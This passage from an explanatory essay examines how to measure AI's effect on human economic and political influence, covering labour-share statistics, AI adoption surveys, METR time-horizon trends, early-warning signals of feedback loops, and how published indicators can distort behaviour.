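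Most of these would need new surveys or disclosure rules, but the labour share already has a long official record. The series begins in 1947 and peaked at 66.2% in late 1960, as Phillips (2026) notes in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. It fell to a record low in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported the bureau's first estimate, 52.9%, on 6 August, about five weeks after the quarter ended.

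Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports a newer figure that uses a different definition. It is based on Commerce Department data and measures pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income. Gross domestic income covers the whole economy, whereas the bureau's series covers businesses outside farming. Joining the two series would create a false, sudden drop of three percentage points.

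Neither series shows what caused the decline. Federal Reserve official Michael Barr dates its start to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports economist Gregory Daco's view that recent productivity gains predate AI. If so, a modeller who attributed the whole decline to AI would overestimate the effect of automation.

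Surveys of AI adoption are more direct. The US Census Bureau has asked firms about their AI use since 2023, with new results every two weeks. But a count of users doesn't distinguish a firm that drafts emails with a chatbot from one that has replaced its staff. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) combined US adoption data with data on investment, wages and share ownership. The result placed the economy near the boundary between automation raising household consumption and lowering it, so a modest measurement error could reverse the conclusion.

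AI developers can see what people use their systems for. Since February 2025, Anthropic has published an index that sorts conversations with its model Claude by type of work. Such data can show which tasks people delegate, but they cover one company's users and don't show whether anyone lost a job or political influence as a result. Developers also decide what to release. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying the material could help other developers advance faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, but outsiders cannot check most of the evidence behind them.

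### Delays compared with AI progress

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate.

| Wait | Length | Growth in the time horizon at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate of the bureau's labour share | 5 weeks | 25% |
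| Commerce Department's share for the third quarter | about 9 weeks | 50% |
| One more yearly indicator | 1 year | tenfold |
| Halving the uncertainty in k with an error of 0.02 | 3 years | about 1,000-fold |

The publication delays are short compared with the years needed to collect enough indicators. Quarterly data could reduce the collection time from 12 years to three if each quarter's indicator were as accurate as a yearly one and the errors were independent. But a recession affects several quarters in a row, so their errors would be correlated and the gain would be smaller.

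Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A tenfold longer horizon is therefore not a constant step in difficulty, and it does not imply a tenfold larger effect on society. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. More skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too, but this has not been tested.

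### Would slower recovery give a warning?

Kulveit and colleagues also call for early-warning indicators of dangerous feedback loops. Disturbances fade more slowly as a system approaches a threshold, so researchers might detect the danger without knowing k. In yearly data, they would check whether each year's losses increasingly resemble the previous year's.

In the three-system example with r at 0.10, a shared disturbance shrinks by 3.9% a year if the coupling k is 0.03 and by 1.0% if k is 0.045. With 50 years of perfectly measured data at a k of 0.03, the standard error of that rate is about four percentage points, which is larger than the difference between the two rates. Telling them apart reliably would take over 400 years of data at each value of k. Monthly measurements would hardly help, because a disturbance lasts 25 years on average when k is 0.03, and 50 years contain only about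 two such periods.

Researchers could also look for larger fluctuations. If shocks stay the same size, the variance of the loss eventually quadruples as k rises from 0.03 to 0.045. But AI could make the shocks larger, which would increase the variance even if k did not change. If automation advances quickly, society may also cross a threshold before enough disturbances have occurred to reveal the slowdown.

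The method is more promising for processes that recover within weeks, such as public debate after a burst of AI-generated propaganda, because researchers could observe many recoveries in a few years. They would still need evidence that slower recovery in such a process is linked to a lasting loss of influence.

### Indicators that change behaviour

Publishing an indicator can change what it measures. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them for control. For example, if a government taxed companies on the share of decisions made by AI, managers could sign off on AI decisions without reading them, which would improve the indicator without increasing human influence.

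A useful response to an indicator can also mislead researchers. Suppose k is 0.05, and a government responds to a record-low labour share by strengthening unions and courts, which raises r from 0.10 to 0.12. A filter with r still fixed at 0.10 would gradually lower its estimate of k to 0.04. The government might then conclude that the coupling had never been dangerous and withdraw the measures that were holding losses down. To avoid this mistake, researchers would have to record when each policy began and estimate its effect on recovery separately.
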